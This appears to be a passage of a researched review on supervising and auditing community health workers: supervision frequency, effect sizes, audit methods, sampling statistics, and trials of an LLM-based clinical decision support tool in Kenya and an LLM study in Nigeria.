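In many programmes, supervision is an extra duty for clinic staff, and much of it never happens. *Initial experiences and innovations in supervising community health workers* (Roberton, Applegate and colleagues, 2015) examines a new maternal and child health programme in Tanzania's Morogoro region. The table covers 132 CHWs who had completed their first training at least four months earlier.

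| Supervision contact | Planned | Delivered, average per month | CHWs with none since training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With clinic supervisor, at the clinic | Once a month | 1.24 | 0.8% |
| With clinic supervisor, in the CHW's village | As often as possible (informal) | 0.50 | 25% |
| With district and regional team | Once every three months (0.33 a month) | 0.17 | 42.4% |

The clinic meetings took place reliably because CHWs came in each month to hand over their reports, and checking those reports took up much of the meeting. One supervisor said of the CHWs' villages, "To be honest, I never visit them." Each supervisor was responsible for only two to four CHWs, so having fewer CHWs per supervisor would not have solved the problem. Supervisors, who also had a clinic to run, said they lacked time and resources. Correcting forms at the clinic does not show a supervisor how a CHW talks to a pregnant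 woman at home.

*Assessing implementation fidelity of a community-based infant and young child feeding intervention* found a similar gap in Ethiopia. Supervisors scheduled monthly visits, but only 52.5% of health extension workers in the Tigray region and 33.7% in a southern region had received one in the past month.

A programme that adopts monthly supervision because it worked in a trial may deliver only half the visits. Trials usually have extra money and staff to keep visits on schedule. Of the 57 successful approaches that Deussom and colleagues reviewed, 44 were pilots with outside funding.

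Group meetings can reach more workers with the same staff. In a Guatemalan family planning programme that Hill and colleagues describe, supervisors replaced one of two yearly individual visits with a group meeting. Supervision then reached 86% of workers, compared with 60% under the standard arrangement, and family planning coverage was about the same under both. But supervisors cannot watch workers treat patients during a meeting.

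### How large the effects are

The broadest comparison of supervision with other remedies is *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed 337 studies from low- and middle-income countries. Most of the outcomes were percentages, such as the share of patients who received the correct treatment. The table gives the median improvement over a comparison group.

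| Strategy | Comparisons | Median improvement (percentage points) | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group problem-solving alone | 12 | 28.0 | 12.1 to 41.7 |
| Supervision plus training | 26 | 18.0 | 6.0 to 25.2 |
| Supervision alone | 16 | 14.8 | 6.2 to 25.2 |
| Training alone | 78 | 10.3 | 6.1 to 20.7 |
| Printed information alone | 8 | 1.4 | −4.8 to 6.2 |
| Information technology for health workers alone | 4 | 1.0 | −2.8 to 9.9 |
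| Training alone, mainly CHWs | 4 | 2.4 | −1.1 to 7.4 |

All rows except the last concern mainly professional staff. If a clinic treats 40% of patients correctly, which is typical of these studies, supervision with the median effect would raise the share to about 55%, so nearly half would still receive the wrong care. The spread within each row is larger than most differences between rows, so a programme can't predict its result from the median.

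The figure for supervision alone is probably too high for ordinary visits, because it also covers audits, in which staff receive a summary of their performance, and reviews by colleagues. When the 2022 analysis separated out routine supervision, the median fell to 10.7 points. Where a programme already had another measure in place, such as training, routine supervision added about 4 points. The high figure for group problem-solving also falls, to 12 points, when programmes that combined it with other measures are included.

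The evidence on CHW supervision is too thin to support a median. The 2022 analysis found only four eligible studies, and their results varied widely.

Costs are almost as poorly documented. In the few studies of professional staff that reported enough detail, a supervision visit cost a median of $46 per worker (range $10 to $343). At the median, monthly visits would cost $552 per worker a year and quarterly visits $184. The CHWs in the Mali trial earned about $70 a month, so one such visit would cost about two thirds of a month's pay.

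### What WHO recommends

WHO's 2018 guideline on CHW programmes recommends supportive supervision, with enough supervisors per CHW to provide regular and meaningful support, but doesn't specify a ratio. According to a summary by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, the guideline also suggests coaching, mentoring, and the use of observation, performance data and community feedback.

A single number of CHWs per supervisor would be hard to defend. Supervisors had two to four CHWs each in Morogoro, 15 to 20 in Yirimadio and 20 to 25 in India's national nutrition programme. In Yirimadio, a supervisor with 20 CHWs needed about 60 hours a month for individual sessions and about eight for group meetings, not counting travel and paperwork. That workload is manageable for a full-time supervisor but impossible for a nurse who also has to run a clinic.

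A trial in Uganda supports the advice on community feedback. Villagers met with health workers, looked at data on their clinic's performance and agreed on a plan to improve and monitor it. Routine supervision continued in areas with and without the meetings. Hill and colleagues reported that deaths among children under five were 33% lower in the areas with meetings, and rated the trial the only high-quality study in their review. But this is a single trial, the effect is unusually large for a series of meetings, and collecting the data took money and skill that many districts lack.

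WHO rated the certainty of the evidence on supervision as very low and made its recommendation conditional. According to a passage of the guideline quoted by HIFA, a health information forum, studies typically "did not compare specific supervision strategies against others". The studies support the general case for supportive supervision, but a health ministry cannot use them to choose between, say, more observation and more frequent visits.

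### AI tools for supervisors

Some organisations now use AI to help supervisors with work they lack time for. D-tree's *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar* describes a Swahili chatbot on WhatsApp that analyses monthly health data and alerts the supervisor to changes such as a rise in diarrhoea. It also drafts an agenda for her monthly meeting with CHWs and supplies talking points and the relevant protocols. All supervisors in the pilot said they felt fully prepared for their meetings, and 95% felt more confident about answering questions accurately. D-tree, which helped to develop the tool, does not yet report any effect on patients. Because the chatbot analyses trends across an area, it will not show that a particular CHW miscounts breaths. A mistake in its talking points could also reach every CHW at the meeting. Ethiopia's HEP Assist, the call centre where supervisors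 consult an AI tool, handles questions about individual patients. Last Mile Health reports that CHWs called it an average of eight times in two months. That is about once a week, far more often than most supervisors visit. But CHWs call only about cases they find difficult, so the supervisor will not hear about a child whom a CHW has confidently misdiagnosed.

### Frequency, content, feedback and motivation

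A simple calculation shows how the effects of visit frequency and content depend on each other. Suppose a CHW picks up a bad habit between two visits, and each visit has the same chance *q* of exposing it. If visits are *T* months apart, the habit lasts *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2) months on average. If visits are monthly but expose the habit only one time in ten, because the supervisor mostly copies figures, it lasts 9.5 months. If visits are quarterly but expose it half the time, because the supervisor watches the CHW at work, it lasts 4.5 months. Making these observation visits monthly would reduce that to 1.5 months. The chances are invented, but the example shows how a programme could cut its visits by two thirds and still correct mistakes sooner, and why extra visits in the Philippines might have helped only where supervision was already good.

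The effect of feedback is harder to isolate because supervisors who give it usually teach at the same time. Gopalakrishnan, Diamond-Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Association between supportive supervision and performance of community health workers in India*, tried to trace how supervision works among 809 CHWs in the national nutrition programme. They counted supervision as intensive if the supervisor had covered at least half of the expected activities in each of three areas: visits, monthly meetings and training. CHWs with intensive supervision had 70% higher odds of being among the better performers. If 45% were better performers at the outset, that difference would raise the share to about 58%.

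These CHWs also knew more about subjects such as breastfeeding and newborn care. Adjusting for this knowledge reduced the advantage in odds from 70% to 40%, which was no longer statistically clear, so supervision may work partly by teaching. However, the CHWs reported their own supervision and services, and any who tended to give favourable answers would make the link between the two look stronger. Supervisors may also give more time to workers who are already keen, although the analysis adjusted for earlier performance and stated motivation.

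Motivation is the part of supervision with the least direct evidence and the one with no obvious counterpart in an AI model. CHWs in Mali told interviewers that monthly supervision motivated them. They also said that their supervisors corrected their errors, kept them supplied and persuaded reluctant families, any of which could improve their work even without motivating them. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a study of group supervision in Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and Mozambique that both interviewed workers and measured their motivation. Workers said in interviews that they felt more motivated, but there was no statistically significant improvement in their motivation scores or their performance.

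## Auditing the work: a comparison from Mali

A supervisor who scores a CHW's work is partly scoring her own teaching. Basil and colleagues compared two assessments of a sick-child programme in Mali from the same year, one by the programme's own supervisors and one by an outside team. The outside team found much worse care.

### Two measurements of one programme

Clinicians from local health centres supervised the Malian Red Cross programme's 441 CHWs in six rural districts. In the round of visits that Basil and colleagues used, supervisors saw 440 CHWs, nearly all between May and December 2018. They aimed to watch each CHW treat one child, and they checked five randomly picked case forms of hers from the previous month.

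The outside evaluators came from RADAR, a Johns Hopkins University project that develops tools for measuring health programmes, and from a Malian research centre. In July and August 2018 they set out to assess a random sample of 300 CHWs, but insecurity and flooding reduced it to 237. An evaluator watched each CHW see two children (474 in all), and a clinician who had not watched the visit then re-examined each child.

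| Measure | Supervisors | Outside evaluators | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature taken correctly | 94.4% | 97.7% | −3.3 |
| Upper arm measured correctly | 82.5% | 86.1% | −3.6 |
| Breaths counted correctly | 88.5% | 54.7% | 33.8 |
| Illness classified correctly | 87.1% | 65.3% | 21.8 |
| First dose given by the CHW | 75.4% | 65.0% | 10.4 |
| Correct treatment | 69.5% | 39.8% | 29.7 |

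### Why the figures differ

The two teams agreed on temperature and arm measurements, which an observer can check just by watching the CHW use a thermometer or a strap.

The supervisors passed far more CHWs on breath counts than the evaluators did, even though they accepted only a count within two breaths of their own, while the evaluators accepted a difference of five. But the supervisor and CHW counted at the same time, and the CHW announced her number first. A supervisor who had lost count, or who wanted to be kind, could easily settle on a similar number. The evaluators' clinician counted later, after a colleague had interviewed the parent, and the child's breathing may have changed by then. The true figure is probably between 55% and 88%.

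Part of the gap in classification comes from the mix of illnesses. CHWs classified 91.5% of uncomplicated malaria cases correctly, helped by the rapid test, but only about half of pneumonia cases. Malaria made up 58% of the programme's consultations in 2018, but only 26% of the children the evaluators saw had it. If the evaluators had seen malaria as often as the programme did, their 65% would have risen to about 77%, closing roughly half of the gap. (This estimate treats each child as having one illness, and many had two.) Supervisors also had easier cases, because when no sick child was available, they used one with mild symptoms or ran a simulation with a healthy child. CHWs may also have been more nervous in front of strangers, in which case the evaluators' figure understates how well they usually work.

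The smaller gap for first doses may partly reflect different definitions. The evaluators required a first dose of every medicine the child needed, while the supervisors' form mentions only "the first dose of medicine".

The two treatment figures measure different things. The supervisors' 69.5% is the share of CHWs whose five forms all showed a dose that suited the child's age, which means that between 70% and 94% of individual forms were correct. The evaluators' 39.8% is the share of children who received the right treatment. A like-for-like gap would therefore probably be wider than 30 points. The evaluators found that CHWs nearly always chose the right medicine but often got the dose wrong. Only 13% of amoxicillin doses for pneumonia were correct.

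The supervisors had not noticed this problem. The health ministry's form combined 39 items into a single score out of 100 for all illnesses, so good malaria care could make up for bad pneumonia care. Supervisors also tended to lack the same skills that their CHWs lacked, and a supervisor who miscounts breaths will not notice a CHW's mistake in counting them.

After the evaluation, programme staff asked the supervisors to lead refresher courses, which made the supervisors study the material again. Staff also coached CHWs on individual skills instead of the total score. Two rounds of visits later, eight measures of classification and treatment averaged 80% or more. But those figures came from the programme's own supervision, and Basil and colleagues report no second outside evaluation to confirm them.

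### What records and observers miss

The Mali figures above come from record review, direct observation and re-examination. Auditors can also question families afterwards, as the outside team did, or send a simulated patient (an actor or parent who presents a rehearsed case).

| Method | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record review | Treatment that does not fit the recorded findings; trends over many cases | Signs the worker overlooked or left out | Lowest; staff without clinical training can do it |
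| Direct observation | Skipped steps, poor technique, unclear explanations | Wrong diagnoses, unless the observer also examines the child; everyday habits | A trained observer, who may wait hours for patients |
| Re-examination | Missed illnesses and wrong classifications | Signs that have changed since the first examination | A second clinician; often a full day per worker |
| Home visit or call afterwards | Whether the visit happened; what the family received and understood | Whether the diagnosis was right | About an hour or more per worker |
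| Simulated patient | What the worker does when she thinks nobody is checking | How she handles real physical signs | Careful training and protection for the actors |

Cardemil, Gilroy and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of methods for assessing quality of care*, used several methods to assess 131 CHWs in Malawi. Observation with re-examination showed that CHWs had correctly treated 63% of children with fast breathing. The figure was 97% by register review and 100% by observation without re-examination. An observer who does not examine the child can only judge whether the treatment fits the CHW's own classification. Every CHW who recognised fast breathing while observed gave the antibiotic, but many did not recognise it, especially when the child also had fever or diarrhoea. For uncomplicated fever and diarrhoea, the cheaper methods gave results within nine percentage points of re-examination.

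The registers were least reliable for the most dangerous cases. Clinicians found fever with a danger sign in 13% of the children they re-examined, but it appeared in only 0.5% of register entries. CHWs may have missed the signs, or seen them and not written them down. Either way, an auditor with only the registers would have had almost no urgent referrals to check.

The registers did show one common mistake. Among children recorded with a cough but no fast breathing, 73% had received an antibiotic they did not need. Malawi's earlier guidelines had recommended antibiotics for a cough, so the CHWs probably thought the treatment was correct and had no reason to leave it out of the register. An auditor can find an error in the records only if the worker wrote down both the finding and the wrong response to it.

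Better forms help, but not enough. Ethiopia's registers have a space for each sign, test and treatment. Miller, Amouzou and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, compared these registers with re-examinations of 246 children. By their percentages, workers had mismanaged 90 of the children. The registers showed 58 of these cases, but also wrongly showed 26 well-managed children as mismanaged. The missed cases and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the registers put correct care at 66%, close to the true 63%. Still, nearly a third of the cases a manager would have seen marked as errors were false alarms. For pneumonia, the registers showed only one of ten wrong treatments. Observation alone did worse on referral, where it caught four of 29 failures.

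Researchers usually judge the other methods against re-examination, and they have since used it to test an LLM's advice to health workers. It is hard to do routinely. The Malawi survey took clinicians away from their normal duties for six weeks. An easier option for rare emergencies is to read the worker a written case and ask what she would do, but this tests her knowledge rather than her practice. When given written cases, Malawi's CHWs chose the correct treatment for 85% of those involving fast breathing.

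### How being watched changes the work

The Hawthorne effect is the extra care that people take when they are observed. *Evaluating health worker performance in Benin using the simulated client method* (Rowe, Onikpo and colleagues, 2012) measured it at 55 clinics. Five women visited with healthy children, said the child had a fever, and mentioned diarrhoea only if the health worker asked. A few weeks later, an ordinary survey team openly watched consultations at the same clinics.

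Across 25 measures, health workers scored a median of 16.4 percentage points higher when they knew someone was watching. They asked about diarrhoea in 67% of observed consultations but only 33% of simulated ones. The median difference was 29.7 points for workers trained in IMCI and 3.1 points for the others. Trained workers know what an observer wants to see, and they used the IMCI chart booklet in 92% of observed consultations but only 43% of simulated ones.

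The true effect may be smaller. Most health workers took part in only one of the two surveys, and among the 24 who took part in both, the median gap was 7.8 points. Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Corrigendum to: comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* that the two surveys also covered different kinds of cases. Hiding the diarrhoea made the simulated case harder too, since about half of real parents mention it without being asked.

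Miller and colleagues found almost no effect of observation in Ethiopia. Registers showed correct management for 66% of children seen in front of the survey team and 68% of those seen before it arrived. But registers are a poor way to detect the effect, because a worker who asks a question only when watched may record the sign as absent both times.

If being observed improves the behaviour of trained workers more than that of others, studies that rely on observation will overstate the value of training. The same problem could affect supervision trials. The 27-point gain from supportive supervision in Benin came from the trial in which this survey took place, and that trial's main results relied on open observation. Some of the gain could be due to workers behaving better in front of observers, although the comparison group was observed too.

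Simulated patients cost $70 per clinic visit, compared with $248 for the Benin team's combination of observation and re-examination. But the observers saw more than three patients per visit, so the cost per consultation was about the same. Health workers detected only two of the 54 simulated visits. The method would be harder to use with CHWs, who often know every family in the village. It also has ethical complications. The women had to refuse any medicine or blood test for their healthy children, and the team discovered afterwards that 31 of the health workers had never consented to take part, though all of them agreed when asked.

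### Asking the families

An auditor can also question families without the CHW present, as supervisors did every month in the dashboard trial at Yirimadio. Muso, which runs the programme with Mali's government, says supervisors choose 10 to 12 households at random. During the trial, supervisors also telephoned two randomly chosen households and one patient for each CHW every month to check that the recorded visits had taken place. Whidden and colleagues report finding no falsified records. Such checks can expose an invented visit, which a record review might miss, but a mother cannot say whether her child's cough was pneumonia.

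Families are generally poor judges of clinical quality. *Measuring Quality of Maternal, Neonatal, Child, Reproductive Health and Nutrition Care* (Marx, Frost and colleagues, 2022) describes the interviews with parents in the Mali evaluation. Parents rated their satisfaction on a scale of one to five chickens, and 86% said they were satisfied with the care, although only 40% of children had received the correct treatment. Questions about what the CHW had told them to do were more useful, because a wrong answer pointed to a specific failure, such as a mother not knowing how many tablets to give.

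### Nineteen cases and a pass mark

An auditor who can check only a few cases needs to know how far to trust the result, and lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS) is one way to work that out. *Tracking the Quality of Care for Sick Children*, which applied LQAS to clinics in the Nigerian state of Jigawa, says the method began in factories in the 1920s. An inspector examined a few items from each batch, or lot, and rejected the lot if too many were defective. The *ZDLH LQAS Toolkit 2026*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, still teaches health programmes how to choose the sample size and the pass mark.

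Suppose a programme regards 80% correct care as good and 50% as unacceptable. The auditor checks 19 randomly chosen cases and passes the worker if at least 13 are correct. If the worker's true rate of correct care is *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* correct cases is

C(19, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(19 − *k*),

where C(19, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 19. Adding this up for *k* from 13 to 19 gives the chance of a pass.

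If a worker is right half the time, all 524,288 possible sequences of 19 right and wrong results are equally likely. Of these, 43,796 contain at least 13 right results, so she has an 8.4% chance of passing. A worker who is right 80% of the time has a 93.2% chance of passing, so the auditor will wrongly fail her about 7% of the time. Nineteen is the smallest sample that keeps both risks below 10% for these two standards.

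Supervisors learn little from this method about CHWs in the middle range of performance. A CHW who classifies 65% of children correctly, the average in the Mali evaluation, would pass 48% of the time. If every CHW in a programme were that accurate, about half would fail a single round of audits, and the programme might retrain them when they had only been unlucky.

Auditors need larger samples to tell apart standards that are closer together. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* describes a check of whether HIV clinics' registers matched their patients' treatment cards. To tell clinics with 95% agreement from those with 85%, auditors needed 76 cards per clinic, and a clinic failed if seven or more did not match. Only failing clinics would then have every card reviewed. The pilots of AI prescribing in Utah also had to settle how many decisions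 a clinician should check.

Even 19 cases can be too many for one CHW. CHWs in the Mali programme averaged about 150 sick-child consultations a year, so 19 cases is around six weeks' work. A team that re-examined two children a day would need almost ten days with each CHW. Auditors can collect 19 records much faster, but they then miss whatever record review misses. Health programmes usually apply LQAS to a supervision area with many workers, which makes re-examination feasible but does not identify individual weak workers. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* describes this use and calls the chance of wrongly failing a good area the "service provider risk".

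A worker who is right 65% of the time has a 48% chance of passing if her auditor marks accurately. If the auditor is lenient and marks 87% of her cases as correct, as a gap like the one in Mali might produce, her chance rises to 99%. Checking more cases in the same way would not correct for the leniency, and would make the wrong result more certain.

### When an audit finds no errors

If the auditor finds no serious errors, the programme still needs to know how common they could be. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

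By the rule of three, an auditor who finds no errors in *n* cases can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30 clean cases, the error rate could still be 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean cases, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. An AI service may handle enough cases for such an audit, but the audit is feasible only if someone can examine that many. Drug regulators use the rule too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so the real rate may be far lower.

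The *n* in the formula must count only cases in which the worker could have made the error. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often nurses fail to refer a child with a danger sign. In the comparison group in Burkina Faso, about one child in 54 had such a sign, so an audit of 300 children would include only five or six. If the nurses referred all six, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, using the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases. To get 30 danger signs, the auditor would need about 1,600 children. To audit rare emergencies, programmes therefore have to look for them deliberately, for example by checking every child who later went to hospital.

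The result also depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials that report no harm. If the audit method detects only a fraction *s* of errors, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *s*). Ethiopia's registers revealed only one in ten of the wrong pneumonia treatments. At that detection rate, 300 pneumonia records with no visible error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 10%, rather than 1%.

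### Who should do the audit

Independence matters most where the auditor has to use judgement. The Malian supervisors and the outside team agreed about thermometers but not about pneumonia. An independent auditor should also have nothing to gain from a good score. In an Indian study that Hill and colleagues reviewed, supervisors scored immunisation workers before and after a programme of supportive supervision. Scores rose by 36% in 18 months, but the supervisors were marking the results of their own work, and there was no comparison group.

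The auditor also needs to reach her own conclusion before she learns the worker's. In Mali, the outside team had a clinician who had not watched the consultation re-examine the child. A programme's own supervisors could easily take the same precaution by writing down their breath count before hearing the CHW's.

Workers should not choose the cases on which they are audited. In Ethiopia, health workers brought in some of the children for the survey, and the survey team found others by going from house to house. Of the children the workers brought, 27% were severely ill, compared with 6% of those the team found. The workers had probably brought the children they were most worried about, which made the audit harder for them. But a worker who wanted to hide poor work could bring easy cases instead. Miller and colleagues also kept auditors from working in their usual areas, so that none would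 assess colleagues they knew.

Auditors are rarely completely independent. The organisation that paid for RADAR's tools in Mali also paid for the programme being evaluated. But it wanted to use the results to improve the programme, so it had a reason to want accurate figures, and the evaluators did report poor results. An outside team is also expensive and soon leaves, while supervisors return every few months. A programme can use a small independent audit to find out how inaccurate its supervisors' scores are, and on which skills, and then rely on the supervisors for the rest of the year.

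## AI second opinions for health workers in Kenya and Nigeria

A supervisor reviews only a small share of a health worker's cases, often long after the patients have gone home. An LLM can check the notes on every patient while the health worker can still change the plan. Researchers have tested such second opinions in Kenya and Nigeria. In both countries, doctors who read the records afterwards thought care had improved. But the gains were small or uncertain when researchers followed up the patients or asked doctors who had examined them.

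### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, a licence to diagnose and prescribe, and far more training than a typical community health worker. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that let officers ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers used GPT-4o. In 62% of these visits, the advice led to no change in the notes. The physicians judged the advice harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the harmful element appeared in the officer's final notes.

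Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it is wrong, might not fully explain those figures. About a third of the harmful answers had left out an important diagnosis, and an officer could leave the same diagnosis out of her notes without having followed any advice. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, the version of this tool that replaced the button in January 2025. The officer types her notes as usual, in five fields: the complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the medicines. Each time she leaves a field, the software automatically sends everything she has written so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. It adds instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines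 and give examples of which colour to give different gaps. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before she can continue. She can then leave her plan as it is or correct the problem, and the software checks any new entry. A red alert is therefore weaker than a hard stop, because the officer still makes the decision.

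Penda changed the timing and thresholds of the alerts after testing them. It first considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave red alerts too often for gaps in the patient's history, and officers who see too many alerts begin to ignore them. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

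Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an alert helped a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri. She thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then she saw a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The model could not have found the murmur, but it had his heart rate, and Njeri could still examine him.

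### Fewer errors in the records

From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of every visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

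In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%.

These error rates are very high for clinics with an established quality programme. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the high rates and the study's non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it cannot explain the result. However, clinicians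 with the tool wrote longer notes, and a shared preference among the raters for fuller notes could explain part of the result. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, score the records. Treatment errors fell by 19% to 22% according to the models' scores, compared with 13% according to the physicians' scores. One possible reason for the gap is that clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. A health service that used one model to advise its staff and a similar one to audit them could therefore overestimate how much their care had improved.

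### What Penda did to get clinicians to use it

Penda also ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who could not see it, which showed what alerts they would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a problem that the model rated red, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them.

In March, Penda began to coach clinicians on using the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used it, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers showed each clinician her rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with her colleagues' rates, much as supervisors did with the dashboard in Mali. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

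The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% after coaching began. Coaching probably helped, but by then Penda had also made the software faster and improved its instructions. Clinicians also began to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which they triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, but changed little in the comparison group. The tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, so Penda still needed supervisors who could find out why.

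The extra checking made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it.

### The trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether patients benefited. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool then decided which cases were treatment failures. A case counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

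Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduced failures.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients in the trial saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without it. Suppose treatment without AI fails in 3% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and AI cuts both rates by a fifth. If officers with AI see 80% of their patients at the riskier clinic and the other officers see 50% of theirs there, the overall failure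 rates will be 2.1% with AI and 2.0% without it. AI would then look slightly harmful even though it helped at both clinics.

The physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But officers with AI showed no clear improvement in using antibiotics correctly for feverish patients, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons covered only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a modest effect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to use the model.

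A physician review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that officers often did not make full use of good advice. The physicians rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

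### How care can improve on paper without a visible effect on patients

The 2025 study mainly used process measures, which describe what a health worker did, such as whether she prescribed the right medicine. The trial's main result was an outcome measure, which describes what happened to the patient. Process measures are useful to supervisors because every visit gives them something to assess. However, improvement on a process measure helps patients only if the step being measured affects their health, and a measure based on notes is reliable only if the notes are accurate.

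Most patients in primary care recover even after a mistake. At Penda, reviewers found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, but treatment failed in only about 2%. If half of those failures resulted from treatment errors and AI prevented 13% of the errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%. A trial would need well over 300,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that difference. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, similarly says that many patients have conditions that get better by themselves, and that better reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

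Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to have 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate is a lot to expect from advice that officers may ignore. If AI actually prevented one failure in five, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 22% of the time, allowing for similarities among patients of the same officer. Bilal Mateen, another of the investigators, told reporters that about 139,000 patients would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

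Patient outcomes in the 2025 study do not contradict the trial. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had come hoping for a prescription.

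Two differences between the studies may also have reduced the effect in the trial. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians intensively during the main part of the earlier study. Many officers in the comparison group had probably also used AI Consult before the trial, because Penda offered the button version to all its staff in 2024 and the newer version to half of them until a few days before the trial began. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have differed less.

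Neither study shows that AI Consult is harmless. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The investigators attributed none of these events to the tool, but there were too few events to reveal rare harms. During the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of his breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

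### Two plans and a doctor in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, judged AI advice without relying only on the health worker's notes. They studied 660 patient visits between January and May 2025, working with 21 community health extension workers in two private clinics in the city of Kano. These workers have a three-year diploma but are often the main source of care in understaffed public clinics.

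An extension worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines. The software sent this plan to an LLM, and the worker read the feedback and wrote a revised plan. She did not tell the patient about either plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. That evening or the next day, the doctor compared the worker's two plans without being told which came after the AI feedback.

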